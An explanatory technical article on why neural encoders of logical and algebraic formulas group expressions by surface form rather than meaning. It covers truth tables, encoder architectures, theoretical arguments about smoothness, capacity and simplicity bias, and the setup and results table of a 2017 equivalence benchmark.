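# Syntax-driven shortcuts in learned representations: why neural networks group expressions by surface form rather than meaning

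## Expressions, equivalence and learned vectors

A neural network computes with vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers. To work on formulas of logic or algebra, it needs a vector for each formula, and formulas that mean the same should get vectors that lie close together. Instead, networks often give similar vectors to formulas that look alike and distant vectors to formulas that mean the same but look different. Such a learned rule is a syntactic shortcut, because it relies on how a formula looks when the task depends on what it means. This line of work began with *Learning Continuous Semantic Representations of Symbolic Expressions* (Allamanis, Chanthirasegaran and colleagues, 2017), which found that standard networks tended to group formulas that looked alike even when their meanings were far apart.

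### What the vectors are for

An automated theorem prover is a program that searches for a proof by applying rules of inference. Blaauwbroek, Cerna and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Guided Automated Reasoning*, explain that such programs can in principle solve any solvable problem, but in practice the number of possible steps grows too quickly for them to solve hard ones. A trained predictor can help by ranking the options, such as the known facts that could be given to the prover. Zhu, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Premise Selection for a Lean Hammer*, trained a network to select these facts in Lean, a system for writing proofs that a computer can check. The network compares the vector of the statement to prove with the vectors of the theorems in the library. Their prover solved 21% more goals with this network than with existing selectors.

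People who write proofs by hand need the same library, and the theorem they want may share no words with their problem. In *LeanSearch v2*, Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026) give the example of showing that (xᵖ − 1)/(x − 1) is irreducible for every prime p, meaning that it does not factor into lower-degree polynomials with integer coefficients. The short proof uses library results on cyclotomic polynomials, which are not mentioned in the problem. When the proving procedure was held fixed, 20% of proofs succeeded with their retrieval system, 16% with the next-best one and 4% with no retrieval. The system combines vectors with a language model that sketches the proof and revises the sketch, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the vectors alone.

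Engineers write requirements as formulas. In *Distilling Formal Logic into Neural Spaces*, Candussio, Sarti and colleagues (2026) work with Signal Temporal Logic, a language for statements about how measured quantities change over time. They want vectors that can be used to predict whether a system's behaviour meets a requirement. Checking a machine's translation of a theorem into Lean against a reference version requires deciding whether the two are equivalent. Syntactic equality in Lean holds only between expressions with identical trees, so it would reject a correct translation written in a different form. *ProofBridge* (2025) instead describes a check that looks for a proof that each version implies the other.

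Most of these uses require more than equivalence. For example, a lemma that helps prove a theorem is rarely equivalent to it. Still, an encoder that places two ways of writing the same statement far apart is at a disadvantage in all of them, and equivalence has the merit of an exact definition.

### Expressions and equivalence

Expressions are defined recursively. A variable such as a or b is an expression, and applying a unary operator to one expression or a binary operator to two gives another expression. The logical operators are ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or), ⇒ (if … then) and sometimes ⊕ (exactly one of the two); the algebraic ones are +, − and ·. Every expression therefore has a syntax tree, which shows which operator applies to which parts. The tree of ¬a ∨ b has ∨ at its root, with ¬ as the left child and the leaf b as the right child. The leaf a is below ¬. The surface form of an expression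 is its symbols and their arrangement, regardless of what they mean.

A logical variable is either true (1) or false (0), and an assignment picks a value for every variable. The value of a whole expression follows from the values of its parts: a ⇒ b is false when a is true and b is false, and true in the other three cases. This is an instance of compositionality, which Oxford University Press's *Propositional Logic* describes as the principle that the meaning of a complex sentence depends on "the meanings of its component parts". A truth table lists the value of an expression under every assignment. Two variables have four assignments. Listing them in a fixed order (a and b both 0, then only b is 1, then only a is 1, then both are 1) reduces the table to a string of four digits, which is 1101 for a ⇒ b.

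Two expressions are semantically equivalent if they have the same value under every assignment. For example, a ∨ (b ⇒ c) is equivalent to a ∨ ¬b ∨ c, and in algebra a·a − b·b is equivalent to (a + b)·(a − b). Variable names matter, so a ∧ b and c ∧ d are not equivalent even though they have the same shape, because their values differ when a and b are true and c is false. Allamanis and colleagues use the same convention, under which c·(a·a + b) and f·(d·d + e) are not equivalent. Blaauwbroek and colleagues instead describe a system for guiding a theorem prover that replaces every variable with the same symbol, so that its predictions do not depend on variable names. Applied to the formulas studied here, that step would make a ⇒ b and b ⇒ a identical.

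The equivalence class of an expression is the set of all expressions equivalent to it. In logic each class is infinite, because putting ¬¬ in front of any expression gives another equivalent one. The number of classes is finite for a fixed set of variables. With n variables there are 2ⁿ assignments, and an expression can be true or false under each, which gives 2^(2ⁿ) possible truth tables and one class for each table. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Logic* (2023) derives this count in the same way. There are 16 classes for two variables, 256 for three and more than four billion for five. Equivalence is also transitive, so if x is equivalent to y and y to z, then x is equivalent to z, whereas similarity is not transitive because a series of small changes can add up to a large one.

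A canonical form is a standard representative of each class of equivalent expressions, so two expressions are equivalent exactly when they have the same canonical form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a method for finding one in logic. For each row of the truth table in which the expression is true, the method uses ∧ to join the variables that are true and the negations of those that are false. It then joins the results with ∨. If the rows keep a fixed order, a ⇒ b and ¬a ∨ b both become (¬a ∧ ¬b) ∨ (¬a ∧ b) ∨ (a ∧ b).

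For small expressions, this settles the matter without a neural network, and Allamanis and colleagues sorted their data into classes by simplifying each expression to a canonical form. Larger expressions are harder because each new variable doubles the length of the truth table. Deciding whether an expression is equivalent to False means establishing that no assignment makes it true, and no known method does this quickly in every case. Allamanis and colleagues do not expect a network to overcome this difficulty, only to make good guesses about expressions that resemble those in the training set. Practical systems sometimes settle for a quick, partial clean-up of the network's input. Zhu and colleagues, for example, print every statement with full names and without special notation, so that two users' typographical habits do not produce two different inputs.

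### How an encoder turns an expression into a vector

An encoder is a function that takes an expression and returns a list of d numbers, its embedding. In a neural encoder the function has adjustable parameters, and training changes them so as to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the embeddings are from what the designer wants. The usual measure of closeness between two embeddings u and v is cosine similarity,

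cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

where u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖u‖ is the length of u, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. How long the vectors are makes no difference.

The simplest encoder counts how often each token, or individual symbol, appears in the expression. Its output vector has one entry per symbol in the vocabulary, and it needs no training. A common refinement, TF-IDF, multiplies each count by a weight that is larger for rarer tokens. In Blaauwbroek and colleagues' version, the weight is the logarithm of a ratio, the total number of expressions in the collection divided by the number that contain the token. Both encoders ignore the order of the tokens.

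A recurrent network reads the tokens from left to right, updating a running vector h at each step by hₜ = g(hₜ₋₁, xₜ), where xₜ is the vector of the current token and g is a learned function. The last h can serve as the expression's embedding. In a gated recurrent unit (GRU), learned gates control how much of the old h is kept at each step. Token order now affects the embedding, but the tree structure is represented only implicitly, through parentheses and position.

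A TreeNN follows the syntax tree instead. Blaauwbroek and colleagues trace the idea to work by Goller and Kuchler in the 1990s on classifying logical expressions. In the formulation of Allamanis and colleagues, the vector r(n) of a tree node n is

r(n) = Lookup(type of n), if n is a leaf;
r(n) = Combine(r(c₀), …, r(cₖ), type of n), if n has children c₀, …, cₖ.

Lookup retrieves a learned vector for the variable. Combine is a small neural network, traditionally a single layer, that takes the operator and the children's vectors and returns the parent's vector. For ¬a ∨ b, the computation looks up a, applies Combine with ¬ to get a vector for ¬a, looks up b, and applies Combine with ∨ to the two results. The vector at the root is the embedding of the whole expression. The design is attractive because it follows the same order of operations as working out a truth value by hand, but whether the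 vectors carry anything like truth values depends on training.

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, processes all tokens together. Each token starts with a vector for the symbol plus a vector for its position, and each layer updates every token's vector with information from the others, using learned weights. A last step, pooling, reduces the token vectors to one by averaging them or by taking the vector of a special token at the start. The encoder of Candussio and colleagues has twelve such layers and embeddings of 1,024 numbers. They include positions because formulas with the same symbols in a different order can mean different things. "Always eventually φ" means that φ keeps recurring, while "eventually always φ" means that φ holds without interruption from some moment on.

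### A worked example

Take the expressions a ⇒ b, ¬a ∨ b and b ⇒ a, none of which needs parentheses.

| Expression | Truth table | a | b | ⇒ | ¬ | ∨ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a ⇒ b | 1101 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| ¬a ∨ b | 1101 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| b ⇒ a | 1011 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The truth tables show that a ⇒ b is equivalent to ¬a ∨ b but not to b ⇒ a. For example, "If it rains, the street is wet" does not imply "If the street is wet, it rains."

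The token counts in the right-hand columns give the opposite result. The rows for a ⇒ b and b ⇒ a are identical, so their cosine similarity is 1.00. For a ⇒ b and ¬a ∨ b, the product u · v is 2, since only a and b occur in both, and the lengths are √3 and 2. The cosine is therefore 2/(2√3), or about 0.58. With TF-IDF weighting, the cosine of this equivalent pair falls to 0 if the three expressions are the whole collection, because a and b occur in all of them and get weight log(3/3) = 0. Token counts also place an expression close to its negation. The expression ¬(a ⇒ b) has the opposite truth value to a ⇒ b on every row of the table, but the cosine of their token counts, without parentheses, is about 0.87. Blaauwbroek and colleagues note more generally that a complex formula and its negation are very close in syntactic features although they are complements in meaning.

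If the truth tables themselves are used as vectors, the equivalent pair scores 1.00, a ⇒ b and b ⇒ a score 2/3, and a ⇒ b and its negation score 0. *Vector space embeddings of modal logic formulas* (Casavecchia, Paparella and Serrentino, 2026) builds vectors this way for modal logic, which adds operators for necessity and possibility. Each entry records whether the formula is true in a particular model. The similarity score is the number of models in which both formulas are true, divided by the number in which the formula true in fewer models is true. A score of 1 does not guarantee equivalence. For example, b (0101) and a ⇒ b (1101) score 1 because b implies a ⇒ b. Equivalent formulas must also be true in the same number of models. The method uses only a selection of models, so two formulas may agree on all of those and differ on one that was left out. *Logical Embeddings for Argument Analysis*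 (2026) gives a similarity for whole arguments that is maximal only when their premises and conclusions match up to logical equivalence, and contrasts it with the cosine between text embeddings, which can reflect word choice and topic.

These constructions have meaning built in, but this requires evaluating formulas or working out their consequences. A learned encoder is supposed to get most of the benefit from the symbols alone.

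### What counts as a syntactic shortcut

The term "shortcut learning" comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. In the paper's toy example, a network is trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars in the training pictures are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are always at the top left or bottom right, so the network learns the positions. It does well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than chance when the shapes appear elsewhere. Testing it on more pictures with the original layout would not have revealed the problem, because classifying those pictures by position gives the same answers as classifying them by shape.

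Formulas allow the same kind of shortcut. Suppose most equivalent pairs in a training set differ only in order, like a ∧ b and b ∧ a, and few non-equivalent pairs share all their tokens. Then the rule that formulas with the same tokens are equivalent is nearly always right, in training and on any test set built the same way, but it fails on a ⇒ b and b ⇒ a. A syntactic shortcut is a rule like this that the encoder has learned. An encoder that only counts tokens has not learned a shortcut, because no training could make it distinguish a ⇒ b from b ⇒ a. A recurrent network, a TreeNN or a transformer could distinguish them, so if one still groups them together, the cause is either what training rewarded or what is easier for the network to fit.

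An encoder's errors suggest a shortcut when the wrong neighbours of an expression resemble it in surface form more than its missing equivalents do. A low score alone is not enough, because an encoder that scattered its vectors at random would also fail to group equivalent expressions. The most telling test uses examples in which form and meaning conflict, as Geirhos and colleagues describe for images with the texture of one object and the shape of another. With the three expressions above, an encoder that relies on form puts b ⇒ a nearer to a ⇒ b, while one that relies on meaning puts ¬a ∨ b nearer. A serious test needs many such triples, made from expressions that were not in the training set. Geirhos and colleagues also recommend trying a baseline that cannot use the intended feature. If token counts do as well as the network, the network's score is no reason to think that it has captured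 meaning.

They add that a good test needs a well-defined intended solution, and concede that one usually cannot write that solution down for complex problems. For logical expressions, at least small ones, the truth table is that solution, but ordinary language has no equivalent. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) reports that large language models rely on accidental correlations between syntax and subject domain, but treats its results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 as speculative because the researchers could not confirm that those models had trained on the data containing the correlation.

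## Why form is easier to learn than meaning: the theoretical arguments

### Small edits and smooth functions

An encoder has to follow the syntax tree because meaning is compositional, but two trees that differ in a single symbol can have opposite meanings. Putting ¬ in front of a formula reverses its truth value under every assignment, and appending ∧ False makes it always false. Allamanis and colleagues call this the "man bites dog" problem in the slides for their 2017 talk, and write that the vectors should follow syntax but "not too much".

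This is awkward for a neural network because Combine, the function that computes a parent's vector from its children's, is continuous. A small enough change in a child makes only a small change in the parent. As an illustration, suppose that Combine never scales a difference in one child by more than a factor L:

‖Combine(u, s) − Combine(v, s)‖ ≤ L ‖u − v‖,

where u and v are two possible vectors for one child and s is the vector of the other child, which stays the same. Now take two formulas whose trees differ only in one leaf, d steps below the root, with leaf vectors x and x′. One step up, the difference is at most L‖x − x′‖, two steps up it is at most L²‖x − x′‖, and for the root vectors r and r′

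‖r − r′‖ ≤ Lᵈ ‖x − x′‖.

With L = 0.8, at most 0.33 of the original difference reaches the root when d = 5, and at most about 0.11 when d = 10.

When L is below 1, formulas that differ in one deep leaf must have vectors that are close together, whether or not the formulas are equivalent. This fits the confusions that Allamanis and colleagues observed between formulas that differ in a deeply nested symbol. No similar constraint makes the vectors of the equivalent formulas a ⇒ b and ¬a ∨ b close. Different operators with separate weights produce those vectors, so training has to make them agree.

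The bound covers only replacements inside a tree of fixed shape. A ¬ at the root adds a step with its own weights, which can move the vector a long way. Even where the bound applies, nearest neighbours depend on relative distances, so an encoder could shrink the difference made by every replacement to a third and still work if equivalent formulas were even closer together.

With L above 1, differences may grow. For L = 1.25, the upper limit on the difference is about 3 times the leaf difference after five steps and 87 times after twenty. The gradient that reaches a deep leaf in training is a product with one factor per step, so it can also shrink or grow exponentially with depth. If it shrinks, deep symbols hardly influence the updates, and if it grows, training can become unstable. Allamanis and colleagues encountered both problems and attribute them to the repeated use of the same Combine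 function, which feeds its errors back into itself. They rescaled every vector to length 1 to limit this.

Combine must also be more sensitive to changes at some inputs than at others, which a single L doesn't capture. In x ∧ y, changing y must have no effect when x is False and its full effect when x is True. In x ⊕ y, changing y must always have an effect. Allamanis and colleagues conclude that the network needs "high-curvature operations", and give ⊕ as their example.

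For a TreeNN with a single layer at each node, a short argument shows why ⊕ is a problem. Each entry of the parent's vector is an increasing function of a sum S, which adds a contribution from the left child, a contribution from the right child and a constant. Write t for the vector of formulas that are always true and f for the vector of those that are always false. Then

S(t, t) + S(f, f) = S(t, f) + S(f, t),

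because both sides add up the same contributions. The two cases on the left should come out false and the two on the right true. If the two false cases get one vector and the two true cases get one vector, the equation forces all four to be the same. A second layer removes the obstacle. The argument is a proof, but a narrow one, since ∧, ∨ and ¬ do not raise the same difficulty.

### More meanings than a vector can hold

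Boolean expressions over n variables fall into 2^(2ⁿ) equivalence classes, which is 65,536 classes for four variables. Giving every class its own label takes 2ⁿ bits, one for each row of the truth table. The encoders of Allamanis and colleagues produced vectors of 64 numbers. At 16 bits per number, such a vector has 1,024 bits, enough to tell all classes apart for ten variables but not for eleven, which need 2,048 bits. At ten variables, every pattern of bits would have to stand for a different class. Changing the last bit of one number would then change the meaning, so closeness between vectors would not show that two expressions are equivalent.

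This proves that a fixed-length vector cannot represent every meaning once there are enough variables. Allamanis and colleagues draw the same conclusion and suggest vectors whose size varies with the expression. But this limit does not explain failures on small formulas. Only classes that occur need separate vectors, and short formulas fall into few of the possible classes. A formula of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 16 symbols is one of at most 2⁸⁰ strings, so 80 bits are enough to record the whole formula. The 2017 dataset with the most classes has 7,312, which 13 bits can label.

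Counting does not favour form over meaning either. Every formula belongs to exactly one class of equivalent formulas, so there are at least as many forms as meanings, and a vector too small to distinguish all the meanings is also too small to distinguish all the forms. Such a vector must lose some information, but counting does not determine which information it loses.

### Hard in the worst case

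A single assignment under which two formulas differ proves that they are not equivalent. Boolean equivalence is therefore in coNP, the class of problems in which every "no" answer has a proof that a computer can check quickly. It is also coNP-complete, meaning that one can quickly translate every other problem in coNP into it. NP is the class in which every "yes" answer has such a proof. Allamanis and colleagues loosely describe proving a formula unsatisfiable, which is the same as proving it equivalent to False, as NP-complete. The NP-complete problem is deciding whether some assignment makes the formula true. The error doesn't affect their argument, because a fast method for either problem would also solve the other.

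Suppose an encoder gave two formulas the same vector exactly when they were equivalent. A TreeNN or a transformer runs in time polynomial in the length of the formula, so comparing the two vectors would decide equivalence in polynomial time. That would imply P = NP, which most complexity theorists believe is false. If they are right, every practical encoder makes mistakes on some formulas. Allamanis and colleagues claim that an exact network would need exponentially many nodes if P ≠ NP, but this requires a stronger assumption, because P ≠ NP doesn't rule out growth rates between polynomial and exponential.

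A worst-case result does not fix how often the mistakes occur or on which formulas, so an encoder can still do well on familiar ones. And if the number of variables is fixed, the problem is not even hard in the technical sense, because the truth table has a fixed length. For three variables one can write down a perfect TreeNN. Let the vector of each variable be its column in the truth table, 00001111 for a, 00110011 for b and 01010101 for c, and let Combine work entry by entry:

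¬x = 1 − x
x ∧ y = max(0, x + y − 1)
x ⊕ y = max(0, x − y) + max(0, y − x)

The other operators follow from these, and small two-layer networks can compute all of them exactly. The vector at the root is then the truth table of the whole formula, however deep the tree, so equivalent formulas have the same eight numbers. None of these functions amplifies a difference in one child, so differences do not grow with depth. Differences that affect the meaning do not fade either.

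Smoothness, capacity and worst-case hardness therefore do not prevent a network from representing the meaning of formulas with three variables. If a two-layer TreeNN trained on such formulas still groups them by form, the cause must be how training searches for a solution, since one exists.

### What training rewards first

Surface form carries information about equivalence. Two formulas with no variables in common can be equivalent only if both are always true or both are always false. An encoder can therefore lower its loss by detecting which variables occur, since this separates many non-equivalent pairs without computing truth values.

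Once a network has learned to rely on surface form, it gets less training signal for learning meaning. Under the usual cross-entropy loss, an example's contribution to the gradient is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct answer. If shared variables and operators are enough to raise p from 0.50 to 0.95, the contribution drops from 0.50 to 0.05. The example is as informative about meaning as before, but the weights that could pick up meaning now get a tenth of the signal. Researchers call this gradient starvation. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) uses it to explain why image classifiers that start with a few coarse patterns come to depend on them and neglect fine detail. The same paper cites evidence that optimisers that use no gradients also favour simple solutions, so gradient starvation can be only part of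 the explanation. Simple solutions may also take up far more of the parameter space, so that almost any search finds them first.

The tendency toward simple solutions is called simplicity bias. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2020 experiment by Shah and colleagues in which each training image joined a handwritten digit to a photograph. A 0 always came with a car and a 1 always with a truck, so either half was enough to classify the image. The trained networks relied entirely on the digit, and swapping the photograph for another did not change their answers. Larger networks, regularisation, adversarial training and ensembles made no difference. However, the 2026 paper reports that treating the top ranks in a network's spectrum as its most important features makes it possible to find networks that do use the photographs.

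In the analogy with formulas, the digit corresponds to the symbols that two formulas share and the photograph to the truth table. The analogy is imperfect because the digit predicted the label perfectly, while form leaves errors that only meaning can remove. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) examines whether those errors are enough to make a network change its rule. It treats learning as compression, where the best rule minimises the total bits needed to describe the rule and the data given the rule. As an invented example, suppose a rule based on form takes 100 bits to describe and leaves 0.5 bits per example unexplained, while a rule based on meaning takes 1,100 bits and leaves 0.1. The rule based on form gives the shorter total description up to 2,500 examples, and the rule based on meaning does after that. On a partly synthetic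 benchmark, the features that networks used changed in the same order as those of an ideal compressor.

If this account carries over to formulas, more data will help only if it includes examples that a rule based on form gets wrong. When such a rule fits every training example, a more complex rule cannot fit them better, so adding more examples of the same kind never makes up for its extra complexity. Kasetty and colleagues also describe the reverse case, in which the simple feature is the reliable one and training on less data keeps the network from learning a complex, unreliable feature.

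What counts as simple is less clear. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying how networks change during training, summarises evidence that they first learn differences in averages, then how pairs of quantities vary together, and only later more complicated statistics. Early in training, language models similarly acquire a component that predicts each token from the previous one. Symbol counts are the kind of statistic learned early, whereas a formula's truth table can depend on how all its symbols fit together. But *Position* also cautions that networks may simply learn whatever occurs most often, and the most frequent patterns in ordinary data may happen to be simple. Generated formulas can help separate these explanations, because whoever generates them controls the frequencies. Changing the mix of examples should remove the shortcut if it depends only on frequency, but some of it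 should remain if simplicity itself also matters.

### Sensitivity to inputs and sensitivity to edits

For functions of bits, simplicity can be defined exactly as low sensitivity. The sensitivity of a function f at an input x is the number of single-bit flips that change f(x), and its average sensitivity is the mean over all inputs. Parity (whether the number of ones is even or odd) has the highest possible average sensitivity, n for n-bit inputs, because every flip changes the answer. The average sensitivity of the majority function grows only like √n, and a function that returns the first bit has an average sensitivity of 1.

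These figures describe how one function's output responds to a change in its inputs, which is separate from how a formula's meaning responds to an edit of the formula. For example, a conjunction of ten different variables is true under only one of 1,024 assignments, and its average sensitivity is about 0.02. Yet negating any one of the variables produces a non-equivalent formula. An encoder receives the formula's symbols as input, not assignments, so the difficulty of its task comes from how meaning responds to edits.

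Results about bits apply to encoders when the formula's symbols act as the bits. Consider z₁ ⊕ z₂ ⊕ … ⊕ zₙ, where n is even and each zᵢ is either a or ¬a. The formula is always true if it contains an odd number of negations and always false otherwise, so classifying it is the parity problem. More generally, *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) describes the sensitivity of a function of token sequences as the number of separate groups of tokens that change the output when altered. When sensitivity is low, the tokens contain redundant information. Formulas usually have little redundancy, since a single ¬ can determine the meaning and the rest of the formula can't correct a misreading of it.

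The first evidence that transformers tend toward insensitive functions came from experiments. In *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022) measured the sensitivity of transformers and LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, with random weights. A randomly chosen Boolean function has an average sensitivity of about 1/2 after dividing by n, the number of input bits. Both kinds of network had lower sensitivity than this, and transformers had the lowest. The researchers then trained both on 1,000 strings of 40 bits with random labels. Since such labels have no correct pattern, any preference for one function over another must come from the network or its training. Sensitivity rose gradually in both as they fitted the labels, but the transformers ended with much lower sensitivity than the LSTMs.

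This bias can help. Where the true function depended on only a few bits, transformers generalised almost perfectly with 10% of the training labels wrong, while LSTMs overfitted. In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) instead put the errors in the inputs, flipping bits at random during training and testing on clean inputs. For random functions of a few bits, transformers typically reached nearly the best possible accuracy on noisy validation data but failed to learn the true function. The validation score did not reveal this failure because the best prediction from a noisy input usually follows a less sensitive function than the true one. LSTMs also failed at this task, although they do not have the same bias.

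Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, supplied a proof for the case of long inputs. They measure sharpness, the average squared change in a transformer's output when its parameters move a tiny distance in a random direction. For transformers that are wide relative to their depth, as inputs get longer the sharpness stays above

(average sensitivity) / (2n) − (a term that shrinks exponentially with width).

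For parity the first part is 1/2 at every length, and for majority it falls toward zero. The reason is that attention averages over all positions, so flipping one bit among n shifts the result by roughly 1/n. Layer normalisation, which divides a vector by the spread of its entries, can magnify the shift only if the spread is tiny, and then a slight change in the parameters alters the spread and ruins the calculation. The parameter settings that compute parity are therefore isolated, and training has trouble reaching them and staying there.

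Their experiments support this at ordinary lengths. Between 4 and 30 bits, sharpness rose steadily for parity, while for three less sensitive functions it was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose. They also trained transformers on part of the 1,024 possible inputs of random 10-bit functions and had them label the rest. The completed functions were less sensitive than the originals, and the gap was larger when the training set was smaller. In *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026) use the fact that any Boolean function is a weighted sum of parities over subsets of its bits. They prove a bound on test error that gets worse with the number of parities in the sum and the size of the subsets. The proof assumes an idealised learner that finds flat solutions with small weights. The bound's constants are also far from practical. For ten parities of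 two bits each, the fully proved version needs about two billion training examples before it guarantees anything, although a version that uses one measured quantity needs 8,192.

Transformers can nonetheless represent parity. Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026), in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, prove that one layer is never enough, because the average sensitivity of a one-layer transformer grows little faster than √n, but they also construct a four-layer transformer that computes parity at every length without layer normalisation. Training still has to find such settings, and a random start is unlikely to provide them. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, show that if the answer must clear a fixed margin, a randomly drawn transformer has probability zero of computing parity at all sufficiently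 large lengths.

Their theorem applies to any function for which too few inputs keep the same output no matter which single bit is flipped. It therefore rules out even the function that returns the first bit, which transformers learn reliably at moderate lengths. Formulas are short compared with the inputs that such asymptotic results describe, so the results only suggest that formulas will be difficult. Applying a result about random parameters to trained networks also requires an assumption about what training does, though the bias did persist after training in their experiments.

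The argument weakens when a network works in steps. Hahn and Rofin had a transformer output the parity of the first bit, then of the first two, and so on. Each answer then depends only on the previous answer and one new bit, and sharpness stayed low even at around 300 bits. Lintilhac and Shaikh's bound for parity similarly grows linearly with length when the model writes out intermediate steps and exponentially when it does not.

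A TreeNN computes in steps, one per node. A recurrent network also computes in steps, and it fits parity easily. The proofs about transformers therefore cannot explain why the GRU and the TreeNNs in the 2017 experiments grouped formulas by form. More likely causes are gradients that vanish or explode in deep trees and a loss that the networks can reduce by relying on shared symbols.

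## Tests on generated expressions: which formulas end up close together

### A forerunner with one variable

A program can work out which generated formulas are equivalent, so researchers can check whether a trained network gives those formulas nearby vectors. Zaremba, Kurach and Fergus (2014), in *Learning to Discover Efficient Mathematical Identities*, trained a TreeNN on such formulas to help a program find more efficient ways to compute a given quantity. For example, one can add up all the entries of a matrix product A·B without computing the product, by summing each column of A, multiplying the resulting row by B, and adding up the entries of the result. The program builds expressions one operation at a time, using the TreeNN's vectors to help choose the next operation.

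Their expressions combine copies of a single matrix A through operations such as products, transposes and row sums, and each expression evaluates to one number. To find equivalent expressions, the researchers evaluated each one on about 1,000 random inputs and put those with identical results in the same class. They calculated with whole numbers modulo a large prime, so rounding errors could not separate equivalent expressions. At degree six, where A occurs six times, they had 24,210 expressions in 1,687 classes. They trained the TreeNN on 80% of each class, and it correctly classified 95.3% of the remaining expressions.

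This success depended on the initial weights. The researchers set each operation's weights to the identity matrix plus a little noise, so at first every operation passed on its input almost unchanged and information from the leaves could reach the root of a deep tree. Without this initialization, the network overfitted and classified only about 1% of the test expressions correctly.

Equivalent expressions can have dissimilar vectors even when accuracy on this task is high. A final layer divides the space of vectors into 1,687 regions, one per class, and two vectors in the same region can be far apart. The training data also included other members of every class. And because the expressions had only one variable, the task could not test whether the network would confuse a formula in a with the same formula in b.

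### How the 2017 test works

Allamanis and colleagues made seven Boolean and seven polynomial datasets, using several variables. For each dataset, they generated every syntax tree up to a maximum size and grouped the expressions into classes by canonical form. They tested networks on classes that were absent from training and compared the expressions' vectors directly.

The size of a tree is its number of nodes, so a ∧ ¬b has size 4. With three variables, ¬ and four binary operators, there are 1,239 trees with at most five nodes and 257,784 with at most eight. These are exactly the sizes of the datasets BOOL5 and BOOL8. A limit of ten nodes would give about 12 million trees, so the researchers kept a random sample of at most 200 expressions per class for their two ten-node Boolean datasets.

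The number in a dataset's name is the maximum tree size. SIMP marks datasets with fewer operators. The Boolean ones use only ∧, ∨ and ¬, and the arithmetic ones use only + and −. The full Boolean sets add ⊕ and ⇒, and the full arithmetic sets add multiplication. An L before the number means the expressions have ten variables, and ONEV means they have one. The rest have three.

The researchers then picked 20% of the classes at random and kept all their expressions out of training. They considered only classes with at least two expressions and fewer than three times the average number, to avoid very common classes that are trivial to learn. They split the expressions of the remaining classes into 60% for training, 15% for validation and 25% for a second test, on familiar classes. A network can do well on this second test by learning what the members of each class tend to look like. But it was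 not trained on any member of the held-out classes, so it needs rules that carry over from other classes to place those members close together.

The five baselines were TF-IDF, a GRU, a stack-augmented RNN and two TreeNNs, one with a single layer in Combine and one with two. TF-IDF here counts parentheses as well as variables and operators. The stack-augmented RNN reads the symbols in order like the GRU but also has a stack, a memory that returns the most recently stored item first, which suits nested parentheses. The researchers tuned the networks' settings on a separate Boolean dataset with five variables and trees of up to seven nodes, so they did not tune any network for polynomials.

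### The nearest-neighbour score

For a test expression q in equivalence class c, the score is

scoreₖ(q) = |Nₖ(q) ∩ c| / min(k, |c|),

where Nₖ(q) is the set of the k expressions whose vectors have the highest cosine similarity to the vector of q. These neighbours can come from the whole dataset. The score of an encoder is the average over all test expressions.

As an invented example, let q be a ⇒ b and k = 5, and suppose the five nearest neighbours are ¬a ∨ b, b ⇒ a, ¬b ⇒ ¬a, a ⇒ c and a ∧ b. Only ¬a ∨ b and ¬b ⇒ ¬a are equivalent to q. If the class has at least five members, the score is 2/5, or 40%. If it has only four, the score is 2/4, because at most four neighbours could be equivalent to q.

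The formula doesn't specify whether |c| includes q itself. If it does, a class of two can score at most 50%, since it contains only one other expression. With k = 5, this affects only classes of five or fewer, so it could matter for BOOLL5, where the average class has about five members, but hardly matters for BOOL8, where the average is 1,111.

No held-out class in BOOL8 contains more than 3/232 of the expressions, so an encoder that placed its vectors at random would score at most about 1.3%. The corresponding limit on BOOLL5 is about 0.04%.

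### Scores on unseen classes

The table gives the scores that Allamanis and colleagues report for held-out classes with k = 5, in percent.

| Dataset | Variables | Classes | Expressions | TF-IDF | GRU | Stack RNN | 1-layer TreeNN | 2-layer TreeNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPBOOL8 | 3 | 120 | 39,048 | 17.4 | 30.9 | 26.7 | 27.4 | 25.5 |
| SIMPBOOL10 | 3 | 191 | 26,304 | 6.2 | 11.0 | 7.6 | 25.0 | 93.4 |
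| BOOL5 | 3 | 95 | 1,239 | 34.9 | 35.8 | 12.4 | 16.4 | 26.0 |
| BOOL8 | 3 | 232 | 257,784 | 10.7 | 17.2 | 16.0 | 15.7 | 15.4 |
| BOOL10 | 3 (printed as 10) | 256 | 51,299 | 5.0 | 5.1 | 3.9 | 10.8 | 20.2 |
| SIMPBOOLL5 | 10 | 1,342 | 10,050 | 53.1 | 40.2 | 50.5 | 3.5 | 19.9 |
| BOOLL5 | 10 | 7,312 | 36,050 | 31.1 | 20.7 | 11.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| SIMPPOLY5 | 3 | 47 | 237 | 21.9 | 6.3 | 1.0 | 40.6 | 27.1 |
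| SIMPPOLY8 | 3 | 104 | 3,477 | 36.1 | 14.6 | 5.8 | 12.5 | 13.1 |
| SIMPPOLY10 | 3 | 195 | 57,909 | 25.9 | 11.0 | 6.6 | 19.9 | 7.1 |
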